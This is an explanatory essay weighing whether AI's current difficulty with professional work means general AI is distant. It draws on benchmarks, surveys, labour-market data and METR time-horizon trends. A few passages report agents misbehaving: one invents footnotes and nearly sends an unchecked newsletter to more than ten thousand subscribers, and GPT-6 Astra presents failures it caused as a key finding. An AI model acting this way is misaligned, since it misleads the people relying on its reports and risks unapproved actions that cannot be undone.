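# Does the difficulty of automating human work today mean that general AI is far away?

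## What is the argument from present difficulty?

General AI, often called AGI (artificial general intelligence), is an AI system that can do virtually every task a skilled human can, at least as well. A narrower version, cognitive general AI, excludes physical work. Several large companies are trying to build general AI, and estimates of when anyone will succeed range from the next year or two to the next century. These forecasts are called timelines.

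Many people who expect a late date reason from what AI still cannot do. Written out in full, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human-level tasks are still hard to automate. AI systems fail at much of what people do for a living, and the successes take a great deal of engineering.
2. The field does not know its next steps. Nobody can list the discoveries that separate current systems from general AI, a complaint that critics often put by comparing AI research to alchemy.
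3. Large investment has brought disproportionately little progress.
4. Therefore general AI is far off.

Hardly anyone states the whole argument at once. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky identified three reasons that heads of AI laboratories and similar figures gave in popular articles for thinking general AI was decades away: they did not know how to build it with present technology, they found even the current feats of AI laborious to produce, and they worked with these systems every day and knew how stupid they still were. The first is the premise about unknown next steps, the other two are versions of the premise about difficulty, and none concerns spending.

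### What counts as AI's present level

The premise about difficulty now mostly concerns large language models. Each is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In initial training, the network predicts the next fragment in huge quantities of text, often with images and sound. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right fragments likelier. In post-training, developers refine the model with worked examples and people's ratings of its answers. They also let it attempt problems many times and strengthen whatever led to a correct result. The finished model can also use extra computation to write out intermediate steps before it answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was written with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It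 reports that recent gains come increasingly from what happens after initial training, though larger initial training runs still help.

Nobody writes the individual skills into such a model, so its makers find out what it can do by testing it. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing systems. Only the failures of frontier models, the most capable AI models existing at a given time, bear on the premise about difficulty, because a two-year-old free chatbot can fail at something its successors do easily. The way people use a model also matters. The same model may do badly when it must answer in one go but well when it can run its own code and fix the errors. An AI model that works through a task in many steps like this, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor without a person directing each step, is called an agent.

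People often judge how capable AI is by what they see in their own workplace, but that shows how widely AI has been adopted rather than what it can do. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems by early 2026. In some countries more than half the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably under 10%. The leading models were much the same everywhere, so differences in ability cannot explain a gap of that size. Price, language, internet access, law and habit presumably explain most of it.

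Measuring AI's ability requires evaluating its work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US Department of Labor catalogue of occupations and collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI output from experienced workers. It found a success rate above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. This rate does not depend on how many employers have adopted AI, but it covers only the part of human work that a language model could sensibly attempt.

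Adoption figures still give sceptics some evidence about what AI can do today. An employer would have a strong reason to buy a system that did a whole job reliably and for less than a salary, so if few employers buy a system, it probably cannot do the whole job. This inference is fair but weak, because firms took years to reorganise around earlier technologies that plainly worked.

### From a level to a duration

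Even if the premise is true and AI falls well short of skilled humans on a great many tasks, that alone doesn't imply that general AI is far off. How long it will take also depends on how fast AI improves.

A little algebra makes the gap visible. Write *L* for the present level of AI, *G* for the level that general AI requires, and *r* for the speed of progress. If the speed is constant, the wait is

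*T* = (*G* − *L*) / *r*.

The premise about difficulty establishes that *L* is below *G*, perhaps well below. To conclude that the wait will be long, the argument also needs premises about the distance left and the rate of progress, and the distance must be large relative to the rate. If ability grows by repeated doubling, the rate matters even more, because the wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings left, log₂(*G*/*L*). A system at a thousandth of the required level needs about ten doublings, which take ten years if the doubling time is one year and a little over three years if it is four months. Measuring the system's current level is not enough to tell these two cases apart.

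Yudkowsky made the same complaint, calling the appeal to how laborious AI work is "something of a non-sequitur when it comes to timing", because the estimate is based on this year's tools and researchers will have better ones in a few years.

The other two premises of the original argument seem meant to supply what is missing. If nobody knows the next steps, there may be many of them, so the remaining distance could be large. And if a great deal of money has bought little, progress may be slow. Both inferences need further support. The number of unknown steps could be small, and progress can be fast despite a poor return on each dollar if spending keeps multiplying.

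AI ability can't be measured on a single scale, which favours the sceptic. Bengio and colleagues describe current systems as "jagged". At the start of 2026, the leading ones answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science, yet had trouble counting the objects in a picture or recovering from basic errors partway through a long piece of work. General AI by definition covers virtually every task, so its date depends on the slowest abilities to arrive, and a fast-rising average may hide one that is barely improving. Anyone who answers the argument from present difficulty by citing a steep curve of progress therefore also has to account for the abilities that the curve leaves out.

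Experts seem to disagree more about how far away general AI is and how fast progress will be than about what current systems can do. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees largely agreed that agents would get better at coding, then at mathematics, and eventually at developing AI. They disagreed on timelines, and the academics were more doubtful than the company researchers that progress would become explosive. Both groups were considering roughly the same systems, although the company researchers may also have had unreleased ones in mind.

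### Which general AI, and how far is "far"?

Both *G* and the word "far" can be defined in different ways. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the common use of the term hides the lack of any agreed meaning, and they list about twenty definitions of AGI and related terms. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Later press reports described an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that sets the threshold at $100 billion in profits, which depends on adoption as much as on ability. A well-known test from 2010, usually credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter an average American home, find the ingredients and make a cup of coffee. Suleyman and Bhaskar, in a 2023 book, don't require a robot,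 but they do require a system to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. The AI researcher François Chollet looks at how efficiently a system learns new skills that nobody designed or trained it for, so mastering a long list of tasks would not be enough.

People who agree about what the machines do can therefore disagree about whether general AI is decades away or already here, if they use different standards. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) took the second position in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego reports that the four scholars, who come from the humanities, the social sciences and data science, believe that artificial general intelligence has arrived. The conclusion of the argument from present difficulty, that general AI is far away, is false by their standard but remains open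 by the coffee standard.

Small changes in a survey question's wording have moved forecasts by decades. In a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers that Yudkowsky cites, some were asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 44 years. For others, who were asked when machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, the figure was 121 years. The gap persisted when Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for the tasks and by 2116 for the full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date to the time needed for economic deployment after the ability exists. This explanation does not fit the earlier survey, which asked what machines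 "could be built" to do. A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that the occupation group had first dated the automation of several particular jobs, including one they expected to be automated especially late, and then had to date "all occupations" later still to be consistent.

The meaning of "far" has also changed. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, recalls that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people with "short" timelines thought very advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, while their opponents saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30. In 2016 one author wrote 8,500 words defending the claim that there was more than a 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. By 2025, as the philosopher Toby Ord notes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), many staunch defenders of long timelines were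 saying 10 or 20 years. A sceptic who wrote in 2016 that general AI was far off would therefore have been making a much bolder claim than one who wrote the same in 2025.

Ord also explains why a single year is a poor way to state a timeline. Forecasts of this sort usually peak in the near future and have a long tail of later dates. In one forecast he reproduces, for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, the most likely year is 2028, but the chance of arrival by then is only 27%, and there is a 10% chance that the wait exceeds 25 years. Under such a forecast, the AI could arrive soon but will probably take longer. Read this way, the conclusion of the argument from present difficulty is that general AI will probably arrive after some date, and this can be tested only when the argument's defender names the date.

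### Where the argument turns up

Much of the argument's written history comes from disputes over AI risk, where people use it to argue that nobody needs to worry yet. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts the objections to such worry into six groups. The group about priorities includes "Too Far", the objection that machines far more intelligent than humans are hundreds if not thousands of years away, so working on their safety now wastes effort. It also includes "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI", the objection that current methods may not scale. "Too Far" matches the conclusion of the argument above and "No Obvious Path" matches its second premise, both applied to the question of spending on safety.

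*AI Risk Skepticism – A Comprehensive Survey* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) adds statements from named sceptics to both entries. Some hold that people have always overestimated what AI can do and underestimated the difficulties. Others say that programs beat humans at chess by brute force, without general thought, so the victory was not a step towards general AI. The writer Erik Larson thinks researchers find practical applications more attractive and so are neglecting the hard work that general AI would need.

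Most of the replies in both surveys are arguments for preparing anyway. Safety methods may take even longer to develop than general AI, the machines might come early, and something can be hard to predict without being impossible to prepare for. This may well be good advice, but it would be equally good if general AI were 200 years away and the safety work needed 250, so it doesn't help us estimate the timeline. Yampolskiy even concedes that the objection about the missing path "may be true". His only remark about the timeline is that the best systems of 2021 did not yet seem to be hitting limits, as long as their builders could find more computing power. Toner's account of the old debate suggests that the timeline got so little attention of its own because both sides treated it as a means of settling whether to start preparing.

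People outside the field also make this argument. According to a commenter on Toner's essay, a room of computational physicists laughed when asked in early 2025 whether AI might soon replace them, and one replied "not in our lifetimes".

It is harder to say how common such beliefs are among AI specialists. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out with a survey. He drew nine statements from interviews with AI experts and grouped them with the help of Yampolskiy's taxonomy. He emailed 1,090 people with training or publications in machine learning, and the 111 who responded, two thirds of them academics, rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

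Forty-two percent of respondents agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Mean agreement was 2.98, almost exactly the midpoint of the scale, but answers varied widely. Academics averaged 3.18, people in industry 2.93 and AI safety researchers 1.86, though the safety group had only about ten members, most of them from a single fellowship programme. Only 27% agreed that "existing ML paradigms can produce AGI", and people in industry were the most doubtful, with a mean of 2.29.

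These numbers show that the beliefs are widespread, but they are weaker evidence about timelines than they seem. The first statement combines a claim about how far away AGI is with a claim about whether to worry, so a respondent could reject it for either reason. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people rated both statements, at least 19% agreed with both, so a fair number cannot have taken "not worth worrying about" quite literally. Field also defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is a higher standard than skilled human work. None of the nine statements mentioned a year or a probability.

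In free-text answers, a few respondents supplied the premises that the argument lacks. One wrote that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all!", which is a claim about how much progress is still needed. Another, after reading a forecast of fast progress, objected that the forecasters "extrapolate naively from a graph". That is a doubt about how fast progress will be, and it applies equally to a forecast that extrapolates slow progress.

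## How much human work can AI do now?

The most direct test of whether human work is hard to automate today is to give AI agents jobs that clients have already paid people to do, and to judge whether those clients would have accepted the results. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, built a benchmark called the Remote Labor Index to do this. Its 240 projects come from 23 fields, including architecture, product design, video animation, game development and data analysis (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Professionals spent more than 6,000 hours on the projects and charged over $140,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few took over 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

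### The Remote Labor Index

Most of the projects come from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The researchers bought samples of past work from freelancers there, added some from elsewhere, and threw out more than half of what they collected as incomplete or unsuitable. They keep 230 of the 240 projects private so that developers cannot train models on them.

For each project, an agent receives the client's brief and files and has to hand in finished work without asking questions. Three human judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good an answer to the brief. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. If the professional's version has a small flaw, the judges forgive a similar one in the AI's. They agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, though agreement was easy because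 most of the AI work had glaring faults. Mazeika and colleagues expect more disagreement as the work gets better.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had a rate of 1.7%. An AI attempt cost $2.34 on average, so price was not the obstacle. The judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the attempts, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%, and some attempts had several of these faults. One video ran for eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes. In one set of pictures, a house changed its appearance from one view to the next. Agents often failed because they could not check their own work, especially when that meant inspecting a 3D model or playing a game they had written. They did well at logos, advertisements, written reports, interactive charts and some audio editing.

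By July 2026, the best AI model could complete about 16% of the freelance projects it was tested on. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives a rate of 16.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, based on the 218 projects that the judges could score before the US government restricted access to the model. If it had failed the other 22, the rate would have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8% for Fable 5, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

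Some of this rise comes from better working conditions. In the July tests, the agents had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs. The spending limit rose from $30 to $50 per project, or to $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A second agent also criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision, and the Center for AI Safety found that this step improved results. But Opus 4.8 had the same tools and critic, and its rate was only about half of Fable 5's, so a good part of the gain must come from the model itself.

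The Center also tried to replace the human judges with an AI judge. After some tuning on older models, the AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges passed 6.3%. For one job, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom and deliver realistic pictures of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. A judge can notice this only by opening the 3D model in the right software, which current agents do badly. High scores on other tests of open-ended work are therefore somewhat suspect if an AI graded them.

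The models' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the number of hours a professional had needed for a project increased. The index therefore doesn't support measuring AI by the length of task it can handle, a common practice that is sound enough in programming. Current models finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail to transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

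The share of all freelance work that AI can do could be higher or lower than 16%, because the researchers excluded several kinds of work. They left out work that needs physical labour, a team or conversation with the client; long-term roles with no fixed end; and work that takes months to evaluate, such as improving a website's position in search results. Much of this is probably harder for AI than the work they kept. They also excluded content writing, because they judged that AI could already do many of those projects and including them would provide little information. They left out most legal work for privacy reasons, and some kinds of programming because the judges could not view the result in a web browser.

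The Remote Labor Index results are compatible with the much higher success rate, above 70%, that Mertens and colleagues found, because they tested single tasks that consist of text. A project in the index usually needs several files, often visual ones, and one bad file can make the whole project fail.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is little help in judging the models of late 2026. Fable 5 led its leaderboard on 23 July, before the stronger models of the autumn came out. The nearest substitute is Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 long professional tasks from 55 branches of industry. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% of them and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.6%. These scores are not comparable with RLI scores, because *Agents' Last Exam* uses tasks with verifiable outcomes, which rules out work such as an animated advertisement.

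### Epoch AI tries to automate its own staff

The research group Epoch AI ran a smaller but more detailed test. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks that he or his colleagues had already done. He picked tasks he expected to be fairly hard for AI, and the agents failed all three.

One task was to rebuild an interactive website for a complicated economic model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, made a site that worked, but many of its predictions were vastly different from the original's. Another task was to write an article from data that Ho supplied. After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, the draft still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again. The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to the group's website and newsletter, which is two hours of dull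 work for a person. One agent failed at the copying and pasting. Another transferred the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the result to more than ten thousand subscribers.

Ho put the chance that AI could do each task by the end of 2026 at 5% or 10%. He gave AI an even chance of doing the website task by late 2027, the copying by mid-2028, and the article by late 2028 or early 2029. He expected the website before the copying, though he would surely have called the copying the easiest of the three.

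In October 2026 his colleagues published a larger version, the Epoch Automation Reports. It tested six models on 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and experiment design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got roughly the background a new employee would get, plus a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

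That number is a score on a rubric, a checklist of what a good result must contain. A model that scores 65% has met about two thirds of the items that Epoch would expect of an employee. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work. Every output would have been sent back for revision or thrown out if a person had submitted it, and the items still missing may be the hard ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the text limit for the models under test too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A report like that can score well on a checklist even though its main conclusion is wrong.

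A model can meet most of the items in a task and still rarely meet all of them. Suppose a task has ten items, and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all ten is 0.65¹⁰, or about 1.3%. To have an even chance of meeting all ten, it would need about a 93% chance on each. Real items are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a model could improve for a long time while finishing almost no tasks, and how the number it finishes could then rise quickly.

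A partial result can still be useful if finding and fixing its mistakes takes less time than doing the job from scratch, but correcting Ho's article would have taken at least as long as writing a new one.

Even a perfect score on every task would not mean that AI could replace the worker. Ho points out that he would move on to other things. If AI wrote better questions for Epoch's podcast than the staff do, the hard part would be asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. New employees also learn on the job, and it is unclear how much current models do. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 test in which frontier models played the same board game 30 times, showed no improvement, and finished far below expert humans.

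The sceptic should not rely too heavily on the 65% either. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work. The Remote Labor Index also lacks content writing. People who design these tests remove tasks that AI can already do, since those tasks no longer distinguish between models, and the average over the remaining tasks makes AI look worse at the whole job than it is.

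A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in its title, and still none met the standard.

### Hard proofs and easy questions

The same generation of models has surpassed human experts in mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites computer-checked progress, made with the help of AI, on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It also cites a reported formalisation in Lean of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every logical step. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model has helped solve long-standing open problems and scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems.

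A system that helps to settle such questions can still fail at a tree-care company's advertisement, probably in part because a proof is easy to check. That suits training by trial and error, and it lets a mathematician throw away a hundred failed attempts and keep the one that succeeds. Nobody has a program that checks whether an animation would please the client. Ho similarly argues that companies find it hard to measure improvement in AI writing because it is hard to say what good writing is.

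An open problem also needs to be solved only once, while most paid work has to be done right every time. Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote Humanity's First Exam to measure this reliability. Its 544 questions need no expertise. One is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, which vary the wording or the picture but keep the difficulty the same.

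The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. For the stricter measure, the researchers took six answers to each question and calculated the chance that four picked at random would all be right. One wrong answer in six lowers this chance to a third. They then multiplied the chances for the four questions in a family, so a family gets full credit only if the model answers every version correctly all six times. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure.

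If a model's mistakes fell at random on 3% of questions, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher, so the mistakes must be concentrated in a few families of questions, with the models reliable on most others. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models, and longer reasoning helped far less with it than with text. This concentration is fairly good news for anyone deciding where to use AI, because it makes the weaknesses easier to work around.

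The exam also makes AI look somewhat worse than people, which the evidence doesn't support. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. They also removed any that fewer than three of four people could solve. Even so, the human volunteers, who had pen and paper but no calculator, answered only 90.8% of the original questions correctly. The best models scored higher than that on a single try, although they were tested on the variants as well. Nobody asked a person the same questions sixteen times, so there is no human score to compare with the 85.8%.

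### Why "human-level" has no single place on the scale

How capable AI looks depends on how one combines these results. Averaged over all tasks, from proving theorems to handling coffee mugs, frontier models may well be above the typical person already, but they are far below if judged by their weakest ability. The automation rate is a compromise that measures the share of projects above a professional standard, and it depends on which projects are included. No experiment can show which summary is right, because that depends on what someone wants to know.

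Even within a single field, AI performance can vary widely with the difficulty of the task. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of its games at the lowest difficulty of the strategy video game Slay the Spire, but only 17% at the highest, where the best human players win an estimated 85%. A single score can also hide differences between models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores slightly higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, but that Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on the programming tests alone.

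Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, judges Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) by a definition of AGI that requires an AI to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do on a computer. He concludes that it is "almost" there. This is a much lower bar than virtually every task a skilled human can do, because it requires matching only most experts on most of these tasks and leaves out the physical world, dealings with other people and, as Mollick says, most actual jobs. Mollick also finds that the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they no longer consist of simple errors. The results of Kelly and colleagues, two weeks later, suggest that AI still makes simple errors in reading pictures, though Mollick's finding may be true of the work he gives it.

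Another approach is to ask how much could be produced without people. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, observes that output in every major sector of the economy would fall to zero if no human could do any of the work. Modern farms have far more machinery than medieval ones, but the machines would stand idle without farmers. Cotra's first milestone, "adequacy", is reached when machines alone can produce anything at all in a sector, however slowly. This measure handles uneven abilities better than an average does, because a system that can do 95% of the steps still produces nothing by itself if the other 5% are essential. However, output without humans stays at zero until AI can do every essential step, so the measure gives little indication of how close AI is to adequacy.

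The premise that human work is hard to automate is true in the sense that AI cannot yet do most complete professional projects unaided. But some human-level tasks are not hard to automate, so a sceptic who relies on the premise has to say which tasks AI still cannot do that general AI would require.

### Effects on jobs and output

If AI can do some paid work, the effects should appear early in freelance markets, because clients can stop ordering work without having to dismiss anyone or leave a post empty. In *Automation is coming for the gig economy* (The Straits Times, 2026), columnist Sarah O'Connor calls 2026 a year of "reckoning" for platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr.

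The figures support a milder version of that. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through more than two million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, demand for the kinds of work most exposed to language models fell by about 7%. A freelancer's education, job history and past ratings also became poorer predictors of who got hired, while the hourly rate became a better one. One would expect this if clients now see less difference between an experienced writer and a cheap one with a chatbot.

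Newer counts show larger falls. An article on a Chinese business site, Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), reports that Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. The data company Vollna analysed more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025 and found fewer postings in 11 of 12 main categories, with writing down 32% and translation down 20%. The fall in writing fits the Remote Labor Index, which excluded writing because AI could already do so much of it. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3%, but the whole market there shrank by 19.1%. Raw counts like these cannot separate the effect of AI from that of a weak economy or of clients moving elsewhere.

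Demand for some kinds of work has grown. The number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, according to Huxiu, while the average income from each fell by 13%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study made with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours in projects related to AI. Both companies have an interest in that result, but it could be correct despite the fall in average income, since a growing market can contain many cheap jobs and some big ones.

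AI's effects are harder to see in the wider economy. Ho notes that by February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, yet the economic impact remained "muted". He attributes this to benchmarks favouring clean tasks with a clear end, while real workflows are messy. Hong and colleagues add that a human must still check and repair work at 65% of the required quality, so the savings come only when the work reaches the required quality.

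When AI takes over part of a job, the gain in output starts small. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the hours, at no cost and with no need for checking, and a person does the rest. Output per human hour then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). Taking over 16% of the hours raises output by about a fifth, while taking over 90% multiplies it by ten. Because most of the benefit comes from automating the last portions of the work, modest effects today are compatible with AI that is already good at a large part of many jobs, whether or not it will take a long time to progress beyond that part.

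Labour statistics also reflect older AI systems. Siddiq and Zhang's data end in March 2026, when the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was still no higher than 4.2%.

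## How quickly do tasks go from impossible to routine?

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to about 16% in roughly eight months. We can't tell from that alone whether the next 14 points will take another eight months or ten years. To make a forecast, we need to compare successive models on one scale. Percentages on a single benchmark work poorly for this, because old models score near zero on a hard test and new models score near 100% on an easy one.

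Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, got round this by grading tasks on how long they take people. Most of the team worked at METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI models can do unaided. Their measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person.

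### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues measured the length of tasks by timing people on them. They put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Telling from four file names which file contains commands takes about three seconds. Rewriting a program that tests trading strategies, with the aim of making it 30 times faster, takes about eight hours. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. For 21 tasks without human timings, the researchers estimated the length.

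Each AI agent then tries every task about eight times, and a program marks the results. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so the researchers fit a falling curve to each model's results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a human, and *h* and *b* are the numbers that make the curve fit best. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half whatever the value of *b*, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. A larger *b* means that success falls off more sharply around *h*. With *b* at 0.86, a model with a two-hour horizon has an 80% chance at a 24-minute task and a 20% chance at a ten-hour one. The curve is logistic, and it is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of task length, which gives every doubling the same width.

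A two-hour horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of very different difficulty. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, never succeeded at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

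The human time is how long a competent newcomer takes. When Kwa and colleagues compared people fixing problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor two hours may take someone who knows the project 7 to 24 minutes.

### The doubling time

The time horizon of OpenAI's models rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days over those six years, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

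In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer. The estimated doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but the estimate fell from 165 days to 131 for models from 2023 onwards and from 109 to 89 for those from 2024 onwards, mostly because the tasks had changed. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour for the best model of March 2025.

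The seven-month figure is an average since 2019, so progress did not necessarily double in speed between March 2025 and November 2026. January's figures for recent years, 4.3 months since 2023 and 2.9 months since 2024, lie on either side of 3.6, so most of the speed-up probably came before 2026. Its size is uncertain because a short period contains few record-setting models. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025, a milder acceleration than METR's later figures suggest.

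The doubling time seems to hold under different treatments of the human timings. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the timings and for people's failed attempts, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, since an error the size of the usual difference between two people's speeds would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than measured.

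### From 27 hours to a year of work

A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours. Going from 27 hours to 2,000 is a factor of 74, or 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 22 months, until the autumn of 2028. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, it would take about 43 months, until mid-2030.

An error in the starting point matters less here than an error in the rate. If the true horizon were only a tenth of 27 hours, the wait would grow by 3.3 doublings, or 12 months at the faster rate. If the doubling time went back to seven months, the wait would grow by 21 months, and growth could slow even further. METR fits an exponential because growth has shown no sign of slowing, but the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential.

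The measurements are least reliable for the longest tasks, where the extrapolation begins. METR's January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had human timings for only five of them and estimated the rest. The journalist Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and it would be hard to find anyone with a job willing to do it. The suite also had too few tasks that the best models failed. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. According to METR's Joel Becker, adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to eight hours or 20. By June, METR (2026) could not set an upper limit on the ability of Claude Mythos 5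 using 38 of its hardest software tasks. The November update could report a figure of 27 hours only because it added much longer tasks.

Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI models to estimate how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI. Difficulty barely rose with length for tasks of two to 30 minutes, so getting from three minutes to 30 was much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. But GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023 and o1 had one of about 40 minutes at the end of 2024, so the leading models crossed this easy stretch in the same years that the doubling time fell. Nobody knows whether the tasks between 27 and 2,000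 hours contain another easy stretch or a hard one. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has units of equal size, which makes any talk of big leaps or exponential improvement doubtful.

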